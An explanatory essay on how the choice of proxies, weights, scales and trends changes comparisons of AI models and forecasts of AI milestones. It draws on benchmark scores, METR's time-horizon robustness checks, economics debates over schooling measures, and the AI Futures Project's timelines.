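When a model scores high but yields little useful work, the score may measure the wrong thing, or something else may be limiting the work. Researchers can sometimes find out which by removing the suspected obstacle. For example, if a company hires more reviewers and its releases catch up with its pull requests, reviewing was the bottleneck. If releases don't increase, the extra pull requests may not have been worth much.

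| Gap | Most likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes the tests, but maintainers reject it | The tests are a poor measure of acceptable code | Let models revise their code after a review |
| Lines of code rise much faster than commits | Partly invalid, because AI may write longer code | Compare the length of solutions to the same task |
| Pull requests rise faster than releases | Bottleneck in human work | Add reviewers and testers |
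| New apps increase, but their use doesn't | Unclear | Show people a random selection of new apps |
| Models beat experts on biology tests, but beginners with models rarely finish the laboratory tasks | Partly invalid, because the tests leave out practical skills | Repeat the trial with more people and models with a wider range of scores |
| Spending on AI rises faster than output | Spending is a poor measure of output | Track the cost of a fixed set of tasks |

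METR's second trial doesn't belong in this table because some people and tasks are missing from the trial, which makes the size of any gap unclear.

A bottleneck makes a test of programming skill a worse predictor of how much software a company will release, though it doesn't make the test invalid. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing. A criterion study of today's models could then underestimate how much the same rise in a benchmark score would increase releases a few years later.

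## How does sensitivity analysis help when no measure can be singled out?

The claim that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5 rests on choices about which tests to use, how much weight to give each and how to convert scores into distances between models. In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers repeat the comparison under different defensible choices to see which ones change the conclusion. If the conclusion stays the same every time, nobody has to settle which measure is right. If it changes, researchers learn which choices people would have to agree on first.

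Each complete set of choices is a *specification*. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the conclusion so precisely that a result could contradict it. "Astra is more capable" is too vague, but "Astra has the higher weighted average" is either true or false. The conclusion could also be a trend, or the date in a forecast.
2. Decide which proxies are admissible and write down why, before seeing the results. Someone who picks proxies afterwards can usually find one that gives the answer they want.
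3. List the other choices and the defensible options for each. For AI capability, these include the scale, the weights, the set of tasks, the link function, the harness and the reasoning effort.
4. Run every combination that makes sense. Three scales, five sets of weights, two harnesses and two sets of tasks would give 60 specifications.
5. Report where the conclusion changes, as well as how often. "Astra leads unless the puzzle games count for less than a sixth" tells a reader much more than "Astra leads in 84% of specifications".

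### Two models and two tests

The designers of Humanity's Last Exam meant its 2,500 questions, which span dozens of subjects, to be hard even for specialists. Models can take it with tools such as web search. ARC-AGI-3 is the set of unfamiliar puzzle games described earlier. OpenAI published the exam scores below in its launch table for Astra, and ARC Prize measured the game scores.

| | Astra | Opus 5 | Gap |
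|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% | 6.4 points in favour of Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 30.16% | 32.54 points in favour of Astra |

Suppose ARC-AGI-3 has a weight of *w* and the exam has the rest, 1 − *w*. Astra has the higher average if

32.54*w* > 6.4(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must be more than 6.4 / (6.4 + 32.54), or 0.16.

The raw percentages may not be the right scale, so we can also convert each score *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as Epoch AI's index does in effect. The gaps become 0.268 on the exam and 1.359 on the games. Astra then leads if *w* is more than 0.268 / (0.268 + 1.359), which is also 0.16. The two scales give about the same threshold because all four scores lie between 30% and 64%, where log-odds rise almost linearly with the percentage.

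The result changes if the models are compared by rank. Each model comes first on one test and second on the other, so Astra leads only if *w* is more than 0.5. Ranks don't reflect that Astra's lead on the games is five times as large as its deficit on the exam.

By the same arithmetic, equal weights in a composite index aren't neutral. In a plain average of the two percentages, the model that does better on the games comes first, because the models differ more on them. Index builders often correct for this by dividing each test's scores by their spread. With two models, the correction makes the gaps equal, so the threshold is 0.5 again. When there are more models, the threshold depends on which others are in the table, so adding a weak model could change the order of two strong ones.

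If one model does better than another on every test, it has the higher weighted average whatever the weights are, provided that none is negative.

### Checking the figures

A threshold's reliability depends on the scores used to calculate it, and these were measured under different conditions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% at high reasoning effort, the only level tested on these games because time was short. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 54.8% at high effort.

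The page for Opus 5 doesn't list a harness, but it dates from July, before ARC Prize started publishing results with developers' own memory features, so the Standard harness is the right one to use for Astra. Even that comparison may be unfair. The Decoder describes a July dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's previous model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

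The exam scores are harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 64.7% for Opus 5, about a point more than OpenAI's table does. Anthropic let the model search the web and run code but blocked a list of websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another Claude model look for answers that seemed to come from such sites, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. OpenAI's table has no such details for Astra.

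The thresholds for the different versions are:

| Scores used | Raw | Log-odds | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's exam score for Opus 5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Astra at high effort on ARC-AGI-3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that the link function matters for scores near 100%, where the two scales diverge.

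Without that row, Astra ranks first if the size of the gaps between scores counts and the games get at least a quarter of the weight. Someone who trusts only the order of the scores has to decide which test matters more.

Changing the weights cannot correct a score that was lowered by worse tools. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points on 2,500 questions, but differences in how companies run a test can produce larger ones. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, Anthropic reports 68.8% for Opus 5, while OpenAI's table lists 73.7%. If Anthropic's tools raised Astra's exam score by seven points, Astra would lead at every weight.

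The choice of tests matters too. OpenAI's table has scores for both models on 20 individual capability benchmarks, and Astra leads on 18. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the two exceptions, so an example that draws half its evidence from that exam puts Astra at a disadvantage. But OpenAI chose which results to include. The table also has a composite index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Opus 5 leads by 63.1 to 61.2.

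### Multiverses and specification curves

Researchers with dozens or thousands of specifications need a way to show all the results. In 2016 the psychologist Sara Steegen and her colleagues proposed one, called *multiverse analysis*. They reanalysed a study that reported that women's religious and political attitudes depended on whether they were at a fertile point in their menstrual cycle. The original researchers had to decide how to estimate each woman's next period, which days to count as fertile and which women to count as single. Steegen's team ran more than a hundred reasonable combinations of these choices. Some gave statistically significant effects, and others gave results that were far from significant.

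Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a graph for such results, the *specification curve*. It plots the estimates from smallest to largest, and a panel underneath marks the choices behind each one. A reader can quickly see whether all the low estimates share one choice, such as leaving out a particular test. In their best-known example, they ran 1,728 specifications to test a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Most of the estimates pointed in the predicted direction, but very few were statistically significant.

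Simonsohn and his colleagues also test the curve as a whole. The specifications all use the same data, so even 1,000 similar estimates are not independent evidence of an effect. The researchers shuffle the data to remove any real effect, rerun every specification, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled data often produce a curve as extreme as the real one, the evidence for an effect is weak.

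Researchers could test a ranking of two models in a similar way. They would toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap the two models' results, then recalculate every specification. This requires results for individual questions, which launch tables don't include.

### Which choice matters most?

A curve can show that results vary without making clear which choice is responsible. The *first-order index* measures this:

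*S* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

*Y* is the result and *X* is one of the choices. E[*Y* | *X*] is the average result for a given option of *X*, taken over all the other choices. The more those averages differ, the larger the effect of *X* by itself, and the closer *S* is to 1. If they are all the same, *S* is 0.

The example with Astra and Opus 5 is small enough to work out by hand. In the next table, *Y* is 1 if Astra leads and 0 if Opus 5 does, using the original scores, four weights and three scales:

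| Weight on ARC-AGI-3 | Raw | Log-odds | Ranks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Astra leads in 8 of the 12 specifications, so the variance of *Y* is 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.222. The four averages in the right-hand column have a variance of 0.167, so the index for the weight is 0.167 / 0.222 = 0.75. The three averages in the bottom row have a variance of 0.014, so the index for the scale is 0.06.

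The two indices add up to 0.81. The remaining 0.19 is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on the other. Here, the scale changes the winner only when the weight is 0.3.

Researchers who vary one choice at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose they start with raw scores and a weight of 0.7, which puts Astra ahead. Astra still leads if they switch to ranks, or if they keep raw scores and lower the weight to 0.3. They would conclude that neither change matters, but making both changes puts Opus 5 ahead.

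A choice's *total index* is its first-order index plus the share due to its interactions with other choices. It is 0.94 for the weight and 0.25 for the scale. The total index is the right one for deciding which choices are safe to ignore, because a choice with a first-order index near zero can still change the result in combination with others.

Running every combination of ten choices with three options each takes 59,049 runs, compared with 21 for varying one choice at a time. When each run is slow, researchers can instead draw a random sample of combinations and estimate the indices from that.

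The indices also depend on which options the researcher lists. If all the weights in the table had been above 0.5, Astra would have led every time, leaving no variation to explain. An index of 0.75 therefore describes this particular list of options rather than the two models.

### Years of schooling or test scores?

Economists have argued about competing proxies for much longer than AI researchers have. *Human capital*, the skills that make workers productive, is a construct, like AI capability. The usual proxy for a country's human capital is the average number of years its people spent at school.

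Hanushek and Woessmann (2009), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, object that counting years of schooling treats a year in Peru as equal to a year in Japan. They prefer pupils' scores on international tests of mathematics and science. Their best-known results, from a 2008 article, use data on 50 countries to explain economic growth between 1960 and 2000. Income in 1960 and years of schooling explained 25% of the variation in growth. Adding test scores raised this to 73% and reduced the estimated benefit of an extra year of schooling from 0.37 percentage points of growth a year to 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. They describe their findings as "remarkably stable" across specifications, time periods and groups of countries.

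Breton (2011), in *The Quality vs. the Quantity of Schooling*, argues that the timing of the data made the comparison unfair to schooling. The schooling figures described adults in 1960, at the start of the period. The test scores came from children aged 9 to 15 between 1964 and 2003, and about half the countries had no scores from before 1990. Many of those children started work after the growth their scores were supposed to explain. Breton thinks any causal link more likely ran from growth to test scores.

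Hanushek and Woessmann assumed that each country's scores stayed the same over the period, so that recent pupils' scores could stand in for those of earlier workers. Breton replies that many workers in 1960 had never been to school. Scores had also risen between 1975 and 2000 in 12 of 15 rich countries with data.

Breton also objects to the growth model. Some economic theories hold that a country's initial stock of human capital determines how fast it grows, while others hold that growth depends on how much the country invests in human capital along the way. Breton argues that Hanushek and Woessmann mixed the two by comparing the schooling people already had in 1960 with the skills of pupils who were tested later. When he used both proxies to explain differences in national income at a single recent date, years of schooling explained them better.

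Breton (2013), in *Higher Test Scores or More Schooling?*, analyzed growth again over a different period and measured schooling by investment instead of years. Breton (2015), the published version of that paper, changed the sample again and added spending on private tutoring, which in South Korea is almost as large as spending on schools.

| Analysis | Data | Which proxy explains more? |
|---|---|---|
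| Hanushek and Woessmann, 2008 | Growth in 50 countries, 1960–2000 | Test scores |
| Breton, 2011 | National income in one recent year | Years of schooling |
| Breton, 2013 | Growth in 49 countries, 1985–2005 | Either one works overall, but only investment does where adults averaged more than 7.5 years of schooling |
| Breton, 2015 | Growth in 55 countries, 1985–2005 | Either one works overall, but where adults averaged 8 years or more, investment has a small effect and scores have none |

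The details changed even between two versions of the same paper. The draft found that investment in schooling raised growth in well-educated countries, while the published version found only a small effect. The result for test scores was more consistent, as neither version found that higher scores raised growth in those countries.

Breton's point about timing is convincing, since children can't have contributed to growth that happened before they started work. But it doesn't affect all the evidence for test scores. Hanushek and Woessmann also studied immigrants in the United States, and found that those from countries with higher scores earned more, but only if they had gone to school in their home country. This suggests that the scores measure something employers pay for, though it doesn't show that the number of years at school is irrelevant.

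The test-score proxy also involves scaling choices, which *Cross-Country Data on Skills and the Quality of Schooling* (de la Fuente and Doménech, 2021) describes. Countries took different tests in different years, and the older tests had no common scale. Hanushek and Woessmann linked the tests through the United States, which had taken part in all of them. They used an American national test to track how American performance had changed, then placed other countries relative to it. They set the size of a point using the spread of scores among 13 rich countries. One version of an earlier index had instead assumed that the world average never changed. Epoch AI faces much the same problems when it joins benchmarks from different years.

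Hanushek and Woessmann's result held up in their sensitivity analysis. But according to Breton, they used a similar growth model throughout, and he changed that model, among other choices. Testing many specifications does little to show whether a result depends on a choice they all share. AI researchers could make the same mistake with timing if every specification compared this year's benchmark scores with sales of last year's models.

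### How strict should the test be?

The economist Edward Leamer complained in 1983 that his colleagues tried many versions of an analysis and published the one they liked. He proposed *extreme bounds analysis*, in which they would report the lowest and highest estimates from all the versions.

Ross Levine and David Renelt applied this to economic growth in 1992, with an equation of the form

growth = *a* + *βM* + *γI* + *δZ* + *ε*

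*M* is the variable under test, such as government spending. *I* is a group of variables that are always in the equation, such as initial income, and *Z* is a set of up to three others from a longer list. They estimated *β* for every possible *Z*. The lower bound was the lowest estimate minus two standard errors, and the upper bound was the highest estimate plus two standard errors. If the bounds had opposite signs, they called the variable fragile. Almost every variable that economists had linked to growth turned out to be fragile. One of the few exceptions was the share of national income that a country invests.

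Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought the extreme bounds test was too strict for almost any variable to pass, because a single contrary result among thousands makes a variable fail. In 1997 he tested 59 variables, combining each with every possible set of three from the other 58. That took 30,856 regressions per variable, or nearly two million in all. Only one variable passed.

He therefore looked at the whole distribution of estimates for each variable, giving more weight to equations that fitted the data better. He called a variable robust if at least 95% of its distribution was on one side of zero, and 22 of the 59 qualified. A later study by Sala-i-Martin and two colleagues compared 67 variables across 88 countries. Primary schooling had the second most robust link to growth, after being in East Asia. Hanushek and Woessmann cite this result, but in their own analysis test scores displaced years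 of schooling.

Extreme bounds would be even less useful for ranking AI models. If every weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, Opus 5 leads at one extreme and Astra at the other, so their order is fragile. The order of any two models that each win at least one test would be fragile too. Even Astra's lead on 18 of 20 benchmarks would not make the order robust.

Leamer's method still has an advantage over a percentage because it makes people look at any specification that reverses a conclusion. Breton's objection rested on a single change of model and timing, and it deserved attention even if a thousand other versions agreed with Hanushek and Woessmann. Whether one contrary result should matter depends on how good its specification is.

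### Which specifications belong in the analysis?

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued in 2021 that many multiverse analyses include specifications that nobody should take seriously. They recommend classifying each choice before running anything. The table applies their categories to the two models:

| Category | Meaning | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | The options are about equally good ways to answer the same question | Raw scores or log-odds, for scores between 30% and 64% | Include them all |
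| Non-equivalent | One option is worse, or answers a different question | Astra with its developer's memory features against Opus 5 without any | Drop the worse option, or analyse the questions separately |
| Uncertain | There is no good reason to treat the options as equivalent, or to prefer one | OpenAI's or Anthropic's exam score for Opus 5 | Compare the results, and try to find out why the options differ |

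Options that are equivalent for one set of data may not be equivalent for another. Raw scores and log-odds give the same threshold for Astra's 62.7% but not for its 99.9%, so in the second case the analyst has to argue for one of them.

Weights are a special case because they often express what a person wants from a model. A researcher who asks specialist questions in many fields may care most about Humanity's Last Exam, while a company that needs an agent to navigate unfamiliar software may care more about ARC-AGI-3. An average of their weights would help neither, because they want different things from a model.

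Including poor specifications can hide a clear result. For example, ten sound specifications might all put Astra ahead of another model. A researcher who wants to be thorough then adds 30 based on a broken test, whose scores are mostly noise and favour each model half the time. Astra now leads in only 25 of the 40, or 63%, so its lead looks doubtful. A researcher can also make a result look solid by adding near-copies of a specification that supports it.

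For the same reason, the share of specifications that support a conclusion is not the probability that it is true. Astra led in 67% of the 12 specifications above. With the same models and scores, it would lead in 50% if the weights were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and in 100% if they were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

To turn the share into a probability, a researcher would have to estimate how likely each specification is to be right. Sala-i-Martin could at least use fit as a guide, because he used all his equations to explain the same growth figures. Researchers have no such figures for comparing proxies of capability unless they choose an outcome and run a criterion study. Where the weights depend on what someone wants, there is no right specification to be uncertain about.

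A sensitivity analysis also doesn't protect against a flaw that all the proxies share. If models had seen the answers to every test in a composite index, the scores would be inflated however the tests were weighted. Reweighting can't test Lewis's explanation of the apparent speed-up in 2024 either, because he thinks the same kind of change in the tests affected both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons.

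Finding such a flaw requires a proxy that doesn't have it, so WeirdML is more useful for testing his explanation than hundreds of new weightings of the same scores.

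## How far do forecasts move when the measure changes?

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend until it reaches some level. This involves three choices: which proxy to extrapolate, which trend to fit to it, and what level means that the event has arrived. If the proxy grows exponentially, the waiting time is

*d* × log₂(*L* / *N*)

where *N* is the proxy's value now, *L* is the level that counts as arrival and *d* is the doubling time.

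Suppose the event is an AI model that completes, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings. METR published three doubling times in January 2026, which differ in how far back the trend starts:

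| Trend since | Doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |

The forecast date moves by more than a year depending on which models are included in the trend, even when the proxy and the level stay the same. The shortest trend uses the fewest models, and it suits a forecast only if progress really sped up and stays fast.

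### METR's tests of its own choices

The starting value of 12 hours also depends on modelling choices. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting method that had made its curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour value includes this fix, but the three doubling times predate it. The mistake had also made weak models' horizons slightly too short, so corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer.

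METR then tested other choices that it considered about as reasonable as its own:

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models | Lower for most recent models |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
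| Allow for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |

Failures on very short tasks flatten METR's usual curve. A steeper curve drops below 80% later and below 50% sooner, which is why the two horizons move in opposite directions. METR tried 11 alternatives. The one that best predicted success on unseen groups of tasks gives every model the same slope and puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

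The public tasks make up about 15% of the total. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that supplies five of METR's tasks. Opus 4.6 solved one of the five on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

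The recorded task lengths are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are probably ones whose lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the best models' horizons. To estimate this effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The results are very uncertain, because adding as much error as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

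When METR made this adjustment and also removed public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. The next table converts several changes into extra days of waiting for each of the three doubling times. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, and the third row assumes that 80% horizons double as often as 50% horizons.

| Change to the example | Extra doublings | 88.6 days | 130.8 days | 196.5 days |
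|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 35% lower | 0.6 | 55 | 81 | 122 |
| Start at 5 hours 9 minutes | 1.2 | 108 | 159 | 239 |
| Require 80% success | 3.4 | 298 | 440 | 660 |
| Require a work-year instead of a work-month | 3.6 | 318 | 469 | 704 |

The choice of trend can delay the forecast date by more than even the lowest of METR's estimates does. Requiring 80% success or a year's work nearly doubles the original wait. Both requirements change what the forecaster means by arrival rather than correcting the data.

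The delays in the first two rows are somewhat too short, because lowering only the recent horizons also flattens the trend. A doubling time of 88.6 days gives 8.2 doublings over two years. If the last model's horizon should be 35% lower and the first model's is right, there were only 7.6 doublings, and the doubling time is about 96 days. The wait for a work-month horizon then grows by 87 days instead of 55.

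METR found that alternative analyses mostly gave results within its published confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. It thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

### Which tasks should the trend describe?

Evidence from other kinds of task supports METR's view. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates a 50% horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

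If these ratios applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the company tasks. It would already have passed a work-month on the easily checked tasks, but would need about five more doublings to reach one on the company tasks. This is a rough illustration, since Redwood's estimates don't refer to Opus 4.6, but it shows that "a month of software work" is too vague to forecast a date for.

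A fixed gap between tests and real work would delay every forecast milestone by the same amount. If horizons on company tasks are always a third as long as on tests, for example, each milestone arrives 1.6 doublings later. A growing gap is more serious because it means that horizons on real work are growing more slowly. Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run trend, and he has little data from Anthropic. Longer records of this kind could settle the disagreement, unlike more runs of METR's tasks.

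### Six routes to a benchmark score

Forecasters can test a method on past data by withholding the later results and checking its predictions against them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict the best models' benchmark scores.

Two of the six methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score directly from its release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. One such measure is the first principal component of the models' scores on other benchmarks, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers and a model's rating depends on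 which models it beats.

The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues put the models in order of release and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square), in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From computing power |
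|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |

The worst method had more than twice the error of the best. Elo was part of both the second-best method and the worst, so whether it is a good proxy for forecasting depends on the other half of the method.

Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo for their real forecasts, although the principal component had done slightly better in the backtest. Companies no longer publish the computing power behind most leading models, and many of those models lack some of the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component, but nearly all have an Elo rating. The backtest included so few leading models that the component's small advantage was a weak reason to prefer it.

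Epoch AI has published the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions from a survey of 421 people. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the results. Cybench consists of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
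|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues assumed the best available harness in their first two forecasts. They had no data from such a harness for RE-Bench and warned that their forecast there might therefore be too low. They also expected to underestimate progress because most of their data predated reasoning models.

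These explanations can't account for SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high. If the forecasters had only misjudged how fast general capability would grow, all three forecasts would have been wrong in the same direction, so at least some of the error must come from converting general capability into scores on particular benchmarks. Their curve for SWE-bench also assumed a model could reach 100%, while OpenAI's audit suggests a fair maximum was about 84%. Epoch AI's reviewer doubts that flawed tasks held scores down, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

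Errors in scores can correspond to large errors in dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level by the end of 2025, within the interval but about a year ahead of the central forecast, though on only five of the seven problems. The choice of harness also moved their forecast for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified by 22 months, from March 2026 with the best harnesses to January 2028 with their simple one.

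### Three anchors for one event

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Among other events, the group forecasts the arrival of an *Automated Coder*, an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. No benchmark measures this directly, so the group has to decide what level of some proxy would correspond to it.

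In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of several reasons was that he had cut the 80% time horizon he considered necessary from three years to one. This cut removes log₂ 3, or 1.6, doublings, which would bring the date forward by 140 to 311 days at METR's three doubling times. The effect would be smaller if doublings get faster over time, as his model allows. Lowering the required time horizon can therefore account for a substantial part of an 18-month revision, even if AI progress is exactly as expected.

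In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other *anchors* (proxies that link their model to the arrival of an Automated Coder). One is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The other is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer.

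The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so subtracting it leaves the part due to AI. Kokotajlo's best guesses are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives log₂(19/1), or 4.2 doublings, which take about 21 months. The next table changes one of his guesses at a time, using alternatives that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions:

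| Guess changed | Source of the alternative | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's best guesses | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's second trial with developers | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | Trend in Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
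| Required uplift 32 | The group's full model | September 2028 |

For uplift, the forecast depends more on the starting value than on the required level, the opposite of the time-horizon example. The required level is clearer for uplift because the event being forecast is itself about how much a company benefits from AI, but nobody has measured current uplift well. Kokotajlo treats the METR figure as close to a lower bound, since the trial lost some of the tasks where AI helps most, and he thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate uplift.

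The revenue method relies on the observation that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index, and on a guess about how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is the measure least directly related to programming ability. Lifland and colleagues accept that it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

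Kokotajlo found that the three anchors gave almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he chose the uncertain values for all three methods and all three use the same model of how fast AI capability will grow. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the values, but admits it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. Agreement between people who chose the values separately would be more convincing.

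### What one new measurement can do

METR's investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026, put recent progress at very roughly twice the earlier pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

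They used the new figure to forecast a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a system that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The methods gave quite different dates:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
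| Growing uplift per point of Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The event is the same in every row, but the dates are more than a year apart. The full model also gave a later date when the group required the model's runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the rise to 1.7 was then smaller than in many of the runs that matched November alone.

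The whole group now expects this event in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, and outsiders can't easily check its evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that the estimate measures pace by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

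The blogger Zvi drew a more cautious conclusion from the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to news they should have expected.

### When has the event arrived?

Zvi also warns that people who talk about AI timelines are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts such events separately. Its members think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, but give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

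The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about artificial general intelligence, each with four tests that a single system must pass:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90% on a common-sense test such as WinoGrande | At least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
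| Technical skill | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
| Acting in a world | Explore all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

Forecasters on the site have generally expected the second event several years after the first. Each event requires passing four tests, so its date depends on the slowest one, and faster progress on the other three makes no difference. Forecasts of the second event are therefore partly about robots, and a model could transform office work without being able to build the car. Requiring one system to pass all four tests can delay both events further, because developers have little reason to train one model for such an odd combination of tasks.

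These criteria make it fairly easy to decide whether the event has happened, but they are open to the usual doubts about proxies. A system that passed MMLU with memorised answers would still meet that part of the definition. A definition based on what a company would rather give up avoids this problem, but it is much harder to check because companies are unlikely to dismiss their engineers to test it.

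Even similar definitions can produce very different dates. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence). Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation* (full automation of labour). Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

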